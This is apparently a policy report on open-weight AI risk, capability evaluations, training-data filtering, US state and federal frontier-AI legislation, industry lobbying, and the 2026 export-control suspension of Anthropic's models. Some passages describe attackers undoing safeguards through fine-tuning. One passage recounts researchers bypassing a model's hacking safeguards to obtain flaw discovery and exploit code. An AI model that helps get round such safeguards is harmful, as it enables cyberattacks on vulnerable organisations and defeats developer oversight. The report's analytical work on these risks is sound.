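| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI's new simulated networks | 4 to 5 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka's index of general ability | About 3 months |

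The row for the new networks gives only the time from Mythos 5 to K3.1 Pro. AISI itself concluded in December that the gap had stayed roughly the same since July.

Open models can quickly become more dangerous even if they stay five months behind closed models, because they improve as quickly as closed models do. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in two closed models in spring 2026, and by autumn an open model had reached a similar level. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects that during 2027 open models will match the closed models of late 2026.

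CAISI tracks the gap with a scale that resembles chess ratings and takes the difficulty of each task into account. An increase of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten:

odds of success = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400)

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task has odds of 1 to 1 of solving it, or a 50% chance. A model rated 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1, or about 91%. This scale lets CAISI combine results from different tests, but a rating is only as reliable as the data used to calculate it. Kimi K3's rating was quite uncertain because it came from ExploitBench alone.

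AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, which may have made the gap look slightly larger than it was.

### A laboratory trial with novices

The best evidence on biology comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of practical tasks related to work with viruses. Participants were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models.

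Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but no difference was statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have helped considerably or hindered people slightly.

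By mid-2025, models already did well on many written questions about laboratory work, yet novices who could consult them were no more likely to finish that work than novices who could not. Written tests can therefore overstate how much a model helps a novice in the laboratory. The result also supports NTIA's view that practical skill is a serious obstacle.

However, the trial can't establish how much risk the models of late 2026 pose. Participants used models from mid-2025, and the best open models have since outperformed those on many tests. So few people in either group finished the core tasks that only a very large effect could have been detected. The trial also did not measure the effect on trained biologists, who may get more out of a model because they can recognise its mistakes. Only a new trial with current models could show whether the result still holds.

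### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If refusals do not survive release, a developer can try to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. For some of them, a program searched the training data for keywords linked to sensitive biology. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8 to 9% of the total. A milder filter used a small AI model to decide which flagged documents to keep in the last part of training.

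The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests but scored much lower on questions about sensitive biology. Attackers can usually undo safeguards that developers add after training within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, whereas the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of relevant text.

That is impressive, but 300 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of what the models were first trained on, and the attacker OpenAI imagined could afford to train on much more. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt or let them search for it. None of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood a combination of fine-tuning and search.

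Partial filtering of training data seems to achieve less than more thorough filtering. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text it used from several biology datasets to train gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on the model's biology scores.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot left material about cyberattacks out of the model's further training so that the release would not extend what freely available models could do. In Moonshot's own test, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the material and 85.7% for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. Leaving the material out therefore kept K3.1 Pro just below an open model that already existed.

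By the marginal-risk test, this was a responsible decision, and a real sacrifice for a company that competes on performance. It also shows the test's weakness, because the released model was far more capable than Kimi K3 had been three months earlier and passed only because a competitor had gone further.

Another drawback of filtering is that vaccine researchers lose the knowledge along with everyone else. Anthropic and the software company AE Studio have tried to make such knowledge removable instead. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of a model. Training on a virology paper always updates the virology module, but updates the rest of the model only about half the time. The developer can later switch off the module, which removes much of the model's knowledge of virology.

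Tests of this method covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Switching off a module worked about as well as leaving the corresponding texts out of training. One model could replace five separately filtered ones, at a fifth of the training cost. The method became more effective as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

A developer could use this method to publish a model without its virology module and give approved laboratories access to the complete version through an API. But Roland and colleagues tested it against only about half a million tokens of hostile fine-tuning, about 1/600 of the amount used in *Deep Ignorance*. Kimi K3 is also more than 500 times the size of their largest model. Anthropic calls the results preliminary and has not used the method in any product.

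Hacking may be especially hard to separate from ordinary programming, because it relies on the same skills. Moonshot's results also suggest this, since its model remained very good at hacking without the attack material.

### Attackers and defenders

NVIDIA claimed in an open letter that broad access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought it at least as likely that broad access helps attackers more, and he wanted to settle the question by testing. The answer is probably different for software and biology.

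Software companies can use a model to look for flaws in their own source code, which attackers often don't have, and one patch can protect everyone who installs it. But an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, and many hospitals and small firms are slow to install patches. Defenders therefore benefit most if they get a powerful model first and use that time to fix flaws. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in spring 2026, it also started an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI, a research group, cites sceptics who point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview and that its launch led to no catastrophe. That is mildly reassuring, but both models were closed, so their developers could monitor users and block suspicious ones.

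Even if AI helps defenders, open release seems to benefit attackers more, because most companies can rent a closed model, while criminals have the strongest reason to want one that nobody monitors. But closed developers do not accept every defender. In June 2026, as Martin notes, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos. A hospital in Brazil might then have had to rely on an open model to check its network. For software, it is probably best to give a wide range of defenders, including foreign ones, restricted access first, and to release the weights openly once those defenders have had time to fix the worst flaws.

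Biological defenses take longer to deploy than software patches. Even if a model helped design a vaccine in a day, people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to millions of patients. Defenders also gain less from open weights, because there are few enough vaccine developers for a company or government to approve each one for access. Attackers face physical obstacles, which the trial by Hong and colleagues suggests were still substantial in 2025. These obstacles make an attack less likely but do not speed up the response if one succeeds. The claim in the open letter therefore looks wrong for dangerous biological capabilities, though nobody has directly measured the balance between attack and defense.

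### Policy questions that tests can answer

A regulator can use tests to find out whether a model that an attacker had modified would be more capable than the best model already available for download. Tests also measure the warning time, which NTIA called the policymaking runway. For hacking, that time is only about four to seven months, so a government would have to agree in advance on which test result would trigger action.

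A testing rule would also have to specify how much money and data the imagined attacker has, and which existing models to use for comparison. The studies made very different choices on both. A developer that could make these choices itself might make almost any model look safe, which is a good reason to set them in a technical standard.

Governments have to make a political decision about how much extra risk to accept in return for cheaper and more private AI. The choice between marginal and absolute risk is also political, and it would have determined whether Moonshot could publish K3.1 Pro. Test results also don't show how much a national restriction in America or Europe would achieve while most of the strongest open models come from China.

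## 2025 and 2026: why developers concentrate on national law

The United States has not yet settled whether the federal government or the states should act when tests show that a model is dangerous. California, New York and Illinois passed laws on frontier models in 2025 and 2026, while Congress argued over whether to override them. The large American developers generally say they prefer one federal law, but they disagree about how strict it should be and whether the states should wait for it.

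### What the federal government controls

A state can fine a developer, but only the federal government can cut it off from foreign customers. In June 2026 the Trump administration put export controls on Anthropic's newest models, and the company blocked all users from accessing them, according to a Cato Institute commentary. Export rules also determine who may buy advanced chips. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let NVIDIA sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China in return for a quarter of the revenue. Anthropic had long argued for tighter limits on chip exports.

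The federal government is also a large customer, and it can damage a supplier's business with other customers. In March 2026, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", as Axios' *AI+ Government* reported. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Such a designation can force defence contractors to stop using a company's product in their military work. Anthropic sued, and on 26 March it won what the law firm Faegre Drinker calls a preliminary victory in a federal court in California.

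Liability is mostly a matter of state law, but Congress can change that. In 1996 it protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, and an AI company might hope for something similar. Congress could also make liability stricter. On energy, state and local authorities approve most data centres, while the federal government controls federal land, interstate power lines and some environmental permits. In March 2025 Anthropic asked the White House to aim for 50 gigawatts of additional power for AI by 2027.

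Finally, Congress can override, or preempt, state law. One federal statute could override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, so a developer that persuades Congress doesn't have to persuade fifty state legislatures.

### Four explanations for the interest in federal law

Developers usually say they want to avoid the cost of differing rules. Bloomberg Law's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) reported that companies had asked for a single federal guideline on transparency so that they would not have to comply with several state ones. Differing rules do cost more to comply with. If one state requires companies to report a safety incident within 15 days and another within 72 hours, and they define "incident" differently, a company needs two procedures or has to follow the stricter rule everywhere. But this is a small expense for a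 company that spends billions of dollars on training models.

Other people attribute the interest in federal law to concern about safety, to competition or to fear of stricter state laws. Each explanation predicts somewhat different behaviour:

| Explanation | What a developer would do if it were the main reason |
|---|---|
| Cost of differing rules | Accept a strict rule as long as it applies nationwide |
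| Concern about safety | Support rules that cost it money, and defend state laws until a strong federal one exists |
| Advantage over rivals | Ask for rules that it already meets and its competitors do not |
| Avoiding stricter law | Support preemption even when no federal rules would replace the state ones |

A public endorsement is weak evidence for any of these, because it commits a company to so little. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) notes that many companies that support regulation in public support it much less in private. Requests that a company does not expect to become public are more informative, and so is whether it supports rules that would force it to change.

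The evidence for the competition theory is thin. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology firms have rarely lobbied in recent decades for rules to keep competitors out, though large firms have often used existing rules to their advantage. The theory fits OpenAI's proposal to ban some Chinese open-weight models, but it does not explain why OpenAI and Anthropic did not ask for a ban on American ones in 2025.

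### The 2025 moratorium

In May 2025 Republicans in the House of Representatives added a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI to Trump's budget bill. The bill contained no federal safety rules to replace the state ones. Opposition grew quickly, according to a timeline by the law firm Fisher Phillips. Forty state attorneys general objected on 16 May, the House passed the bill on 22 May, and by 3 June the ban's opponents in Congress ranged from Marjorie Taylor Greene on the right to Elizabeth Warren on the left.

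Senate Republicans then tried to make the ban a condition for receiving federal broadband money. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* credits the defeat to worker and consumer advocates, who argued that the ban would take away legal tools states were already using.

Developers were divided over the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. According to the Financial Times, lobbyists for Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft urged the Senate to pass it. OpenAI had asked for relief from state laws in March, and Sam Altman told a Senate committee in May that complying with fifty different sets of rules would be very difficult. Anthropic opposed the moratorium. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, asked Congress for transparency rules instead in a New York Times essay of 5 June, according to CryptoSlate's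 *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*.

This moratorium would have given Google ten years without state rules, whether or not Congress ever wrote the national framework Google favoured. The cost of differing state rules therefore does not fully explain support for the moratorium, because a company that objected only to inconsistency would have wanted a federal standard in the same bill.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

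Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the replacement for the vetoed SB 1047, on 29 September 2025. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days (KQED, 2025), and sooner if lives are in immediate danger. The law does not let the state stop a model's release.

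SB 53 burdens open-weight developers much less than SB 1047 would have, because it omits the duty of care for copies that other people modify. Companies must describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft, but they may still choose to publish those weights.

Anthropic was the first large developer to support the bill. In its endorsement, Anthropic (2025) said it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state ones but that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with a federal agency. After Newsom signed the bill, Meta called it a positive step. Google did not endorse the bill, and trade groups it belonged to lobbied against it.

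New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The original text would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this prohibition and brought the law close to SB 53, though with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Hochul signed it in December, and it takes effect in January 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the final version but repeated that they wanted a federal law.

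These endorsements are weak evidence of motives, because the laws mostly require what the large developers had already promised to do. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that across the country up to June 2026, the strictest bills failed and modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law.

### The December 2025 executive order

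Trump kept pressing for preemption after the Senate vote. In November 2025 he demanded "one Federal Standard" for AI, and a month later he signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard" (WLF 2026, the blog of a free-market legal foundation). Because an executive order cannot repeal a state law, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states. He also told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome state laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. Axios expected the frontier laws of California and New York to be among the first targets.

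The task force's legal position was weak. The order's supporters argued that state AI laws place an unconstitutional burden on commerce between states. LawAI, a legal research group, reviewed this argument in a draft of the order and called it "legally meritless". In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all of the affected farms were in other states. Under that ruling, a state law is generally valid unless it deliberately favours local businesses over outside ones, and SB 53 treats developers in Texas and San Francisco the same.

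Faegre Drinker reported that the administration also missed its March 2026 deadlines for the list of state laws and a planned statement from the Federal Trade Commission. The order was therefore of limited practical use to OpenAI and Google, which had asked for federal preemption but still had to comply with SB 53 from 1 January. Anthropic had a different complaint, which was that it wanted federal transparency rules before the states lost theirs.

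### Congress tries again in 2026

Illinois went further than California in May 2026. Its legislature passed SB 315, which requires an outside auditor to check large developers' safety practices every year. The votes were 110 to 0 and 52 to 5, and Governing (2026) reported that AI companies supported the bill. In Congress, most of the important proposals now combined preemption with federal duties:

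| 2026 | Proposal | Main federal rules | Effect on the states |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Great American AI Act (draft) | Transparency, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, independent verification | Three-year preemption |
| July | FRONTIER Act | Safety frameworks, outside audits, incident reports to a new under secretary of commerce | Displaces laws such as SB 53 and RAISE |
| September | Senate negotiators' draft | A duty of care, and power to block unsafe models | Overrides state AI laws |
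| October | Anthropic's draft | Safety plans, regular evaluations, suspension by a court | Displaces state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the first two. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares their June draft with the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft the best federal framework so far but worse than nothing as written, because it would override too many state laws.

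The FRONTIER Act is an updated version of part of that draft. Capitol Releases' *What They're Saying*, a statement from Trahan's office, describes a tiered system with the heaviest duties for the largest developers. The September draft came from the Senate, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised it from a Reuters report. By then, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development*).

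On 10 June, Anthropic told Congress not to block state laws without passing a "rigorous" federal law that addressed catastrophic risks and required independent tests of the most powerful models (The American Bazaar, 2026). The company seems to have influenced the timing of federal legislation. Newsquawk (2026), relaying a Punchbowl report, said senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had been close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. That account relies on unnamed sources and does not describe the disagreements.

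By early December Congress had passed none of these bills. The states continued to legislate, and in September Newsom signed two more AI bills. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, one of them, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 2029, but neither requires a "kill switch" for models.

### Anthropic and OpenAI in Massachusetts

In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate added rules for frontier models to an economic development bill. Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI wrote to legislators in August asking them to copy Illinois instead, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026). The House version contains no rules for frontier models, so OpenAI is asking the negotiators to adopt text that neither chamber has passed.

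| | Senate text, supported by Anthropic | Illinois approach, supported by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of whether the company complies with the law | Every year | Every year |
| Outside evaluation of the models' dangers | At least every 120 days | None |
| What the outsiders assess | The company's compliance and the actual risk | Whether the company follows its own safety guidelines and makes the required disclosures |

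Suppose a company's guidelines call for a test of whether its model can help a novice grow a known virus. The company runs the test, finds that the model doesn't help, and publishes the result. An auditor under the Illinois approach would find that the company had followed its guidelines. An evaluator under the Senate text could object that the test was too weak, run a more rigorous one, and conclude that the model is dangerous.

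The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), the amendment that contains these rules, also requires a developer to publish its own risk report and update it every 180 days. The report must cover models used only internally if they are much more capable than the developer's public ones. The evaluators must examine whether the models can automate AI research and say whether they disagree with the developer's report. They may not depend financially on the developer, although it can pay them at market rates if no other funding exists. The attorney general would publish standards for evaluators and look into licensing them.

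OpenAI's head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Senate's evaluations to taking the engine apart and reassembling it. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) also reports OpenAI's warning that the evaluations would slow the release of models that help defend against cyberattacks. This warning seems overstated. The evaluations would take staff time, but the Senate text does not require developers to wait for one before releasing a model, and the state could not use the findings to halt development.

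OpenAI's objections suggest that it wants to avoid a stricter rule as well as differing rules. If differing rules were its only concern, it could propose the Massachusetts text as the national standard, but it objects to the evaluations themselves. Google also opposed the text, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. In a joint letter on an earlier Massachusetts bill, two trade associations, CCIA (which includes Google) and SIIA, objected even to an annual audit (CCIA and SIIA, 2026).

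Anthropic's support is better evidence of concern about safety than its endorsement of SB 53 was, because evaluators who can publicly contradict a company every four months are a real burden. But Anthropic had already promised in its safety policy to publish regular risk reports, so the change would probably be smaller for it than for its competitors.

For open-weight models, an evaluation three months after release would mainly help the developer to decide about the next model.

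Negotiators from the two chambers of the Massachusetts legislature have had the bill since 30 July (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). If they do not agree by the end of the session on 5 January 2027, the bill dies.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The 37-page document does not name Anthropic, but a company spokesperson confirmed the draft. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the spokesperson said it contained proposals Anthropic had been making to federal and state legislators since June.

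The draft covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Llama 3.1 405B would therefore fall under it, though not under SB 53. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, reports that the draft also has a second test based on revenue of $500 million, would make the largest developers publish safety plans, and would require outside evaluations every 180 days.

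An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours after completing the assessment to tell the Commerce Department. To block the model, the department would then have to petition a federal court in Washington and show that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. If the court agreed, it could suspend the model for an initial 45 days. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

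Safety advocates attacked the draft as weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objected that evaluators could certify themselves, without a licence or any official standard to meet. Bullock expected evaluators to compete by offering cheaper, less demanding audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft required the court to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, its users and the public, but did not mention the harm of leaving the model available. A court could hardly ignore that harm, since it would be the reason for the petition, but the wording favours the developer.

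The most serious criticism is that only Congress could strengthen the draft's rules if they proved too weak. The draft would displace the main state laws on frontier models and prevent the Commerce Department from ever setting standards for evaluators or for safe models. Hashim did find some parts of the draft better than the FRONTIER Act, including those on company security and on models that automate AI research.

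Anthropic had reasons to want a court involved. The Pentagon had labelled it a security risk in March, and in June the administration had in effect forced its newest models offline without a public explanation. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic now feared how the government would treat it more than it feared that the government would be unable to regulate everyone. Requiring a judge's approval is a sensible protection against arbitrary orders, but a law can include it without leaving evaluators unlicensed or permanently banning federal standards.

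The draft is also hard to reconcile with what Anthropic had supported in Massachusetts. It would override the state evaluations that the company had praised two months earlier and replace them with less frequent ones. In June Anthropic had said it would support preemption only if the federal law was rigorous, and this draft does not seem more rigorous than the Massachusetts text. Of the company's proposals, this one most supports the idea that it wants to limit stricter law, though its wish to protect itself from the Trump administration also explains much of the draft.

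Anthropic answered the criticism within days. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company had told legislators the same. Cimino suggested later proposals would deal with some of the other problems.

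Under the draft, a court-ordered suspension would have little effect on an open-weight model that had already been published. To get a suspension in time, the Commerce Department would have to show before publication that the harm was imminent.

### Lobbying and election money

OpenAI reported spending about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, up from $1.76 million in 2024. Anthropic also reported about $3 million, up from $720,000. Meta reported about $26 million in 2025. These totals cover every subject the companies lobbied on, so they do not show how much went into preemption or open weights.

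Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise unlimited money but may not coordinate its spending with candidates. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It supports candidates who favour lighter regulation. In November 2025 it named its first target, Alex Bores, a congressional candidate and a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Meta set up separate committees for state elections.

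In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First, a group that supports candidates who favour safety rules. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported that Leading the Future, a committee on the opposing side, planned to spend $125 million that year. These figures do not measure what each side spent on the elections, because one is a single company's donation and the other is a committee's plan.

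Donors from the AI industry have funded both sides, so it is hard to say what "the industry" as a whole wants. Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz would gain from a weak federal law that overrode state rules. Anthropic's donation supports its stated safety aims and also buys influence over the rules that it and its competitors will have to follow.

### Regulatory capture

People often describe this influence as regulatory capture. Wei and colleagues use the term only for policies that harm the public interest and result from industry influence. Their definition excludes lobbying that fails, as well as lobbying that persuades Congress to pass a good law.

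Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Most of the experts worked in universities, research organisations, think tanks or advocacy groups. One was a congressional staffer and another a former one. The team did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Experts in these shares of the interviews considered the following channels of influence important:

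| Channel | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, such as defining which risks deserve attention | 15 |
| Advocacy, including private meetings with officials | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Control of information about models | 9 |

Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. Their main fear was that rules would be too weak or would never come, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One of the three thought raising barriers made little sense when training a model could already cost a billion dollars. A former congressional staffer suggested that a company might want its existing practices written into law, so that it would avoid new expenses while its competitors had to catch up. SB 53 and the Massachusetts text could both have this effect.

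One interviewee suspected that some companies were deliberately delaying the work of AI standards bodies. This would matter for committees such as Europe's JTC 21, but the study includes no case that proves deliberate delay.

The study used a small, non-random sample and recorded what outsiders believed companies were doing. The interviews took place before California passed SB 1047, before the later state laws, and before developers earned large revenues from their models. Wei and colleagues warn against using the results to predict what would happen once governments passed more rules.

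Birhane, Angius and colleagues are more alarmed in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, which urges governments to treat regulatory capture as an emergency. They identified 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms, most often attempts to shape public debate or get around existing laws. But that count does not show how many attempts succeeded or made policy worse. Under Wei and colleagues' stricter definition, the leaked Anthropic draft is an attempt to influence policy, and it could become capture only if Congress passed it and the public were worse off.

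### The antitrust suit

Developers also face a legal risk when they call for caution together. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, by then called SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, the subscribers claimed that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development.

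American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. An agreement among AI companies to slow development could leave subscribers paying the same price for worse products. Subscribers who sued would have to prove that an agreement existed, and similar public statements by several executives would not be enough by themselves. Courts also generally protect companies that jointly ask the government for regulation, even when the rules would reduce competition.

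Amodei had asked the federal government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. A state cannot exempt companies from federal antitrust law simply by allowing them to cooperate. A federal law that required every developer to delay a dangerous model would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because developers would be obeying the law and would not need an agreement with their competitors.

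## May to September 2026: the US dispute over testing and open-weight models

While Congress debated frontier AI bills in the summer of 2026, the Trump administration acted without a new law. It ordered a voluntary review of the most capable models and, ten days later, forced two of Anthropic's models offline. Reports that officials might also restrict Chinese open-weight models then led most of the American industry to publicly defend open weights.

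### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump planned to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May but cancelled the event. According to PBS, he told reporters he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. He had reportedly taken calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other industry leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

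The main change was to how long the government could have a model before the developer gave it to other partners. The May draft allowed up to 90 days. Some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June, allows up to 30.

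The order gave officials 60 days to design a review with these steps:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) sets a threshold, using classified tests of how well models can hack. A model above it is a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on meets the threshold.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
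4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can find and fix flaws before attackers have the same model.

Every step is voluntary, and the order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence for publishing or releasing a model. Biden's 2023 order required companies to report on models above a public compute threshold. Trump's threshold is based on what a model can do, which is a better guide to danger, but it isn't public. The review also covers only hacking, so it would exclude a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a biological weapon.

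### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Anthropic had not released its previous Mythos model to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic released Fable 5 less than three months after judging that no existing safeguards were good enough.

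At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that the company had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

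The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic later learned that researchers at Amazon, one of its main investors, had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the bypass was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports Sacks's account of the government's side, which was that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Anthropic refused, and that the bypass could have made a cyber weapon work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the bypass narrow and the flaws minor and already known. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would practically stop new releases.

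Anthropic's argument was about marginal risk, and the company later published supporting evidence. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but Amazon and the government had the original report and could check the results. If the results are right, taking Fable 5 offline denied attackers very little.

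Three days after the shutdown, about 100 cybersecurity leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse its decision, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*. Z.AI launched its open-weight GLM-5.2 the day after the models went offline and cited the order as proof that customers could not rely on American models, and its shares rose 33%.

There was also reason to doubt that the government's concerns were purely technical. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was still fighting Anthropic in court, celebrated the order.

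### Is using a model an export?

Under the US "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California can count as exporting it to the engineer's home country. The Commerce Department can immediately impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, as it did here. It had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

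It is hard to say what Anthropic was exporting. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities:

| Possible export | Argument for treating it as one | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | They are the technology itself | They stay on the company's servers, so a control would affect foreign staff but not ordinary users |
| Particular answers | An answer could contain information needed to build a controlled hacking tool | This would justify blocking dangerous answers, but a ban on all use only if the filters did not work |
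| Any use of the model | A foreign user gets the benefit of the technology | Export rules have not usually covered software that people use over the internet |

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical of the government's case. A user sends text to Fable and receives text back, without seeing the weights or the code. In 2016 the department explained that being able to access a technology does not in itself count as its "release". The letter also applied to foreigners from every country, although the rule it cited concerns military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China.

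The government's best reply is that access begins to look like a transfer of the technology if a Chinese company can use distillation, which means training a rival model on Fable's answers. But ordinary software raises a similar problem. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover that version. The possibility of slow and imperfect copying has therefore not been enough in the past to bring such software under the rule.

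The House of Representatives also seems to have thought that the law had a gap. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the remote use of controlled technology. The bill would have been unnecessary if the existing rules clearly covered remote use. A legal technology company sued over the Anthropic order on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls a week later.

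### How access returned

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a small group of approved American organisations, but its letter left the controls on Fable 5 in place, Fortune (2026) reported. On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupted harmless programming work more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This is awkward for the government's case, since the supposed inadequacy of the old safeguards was the reason for the order.

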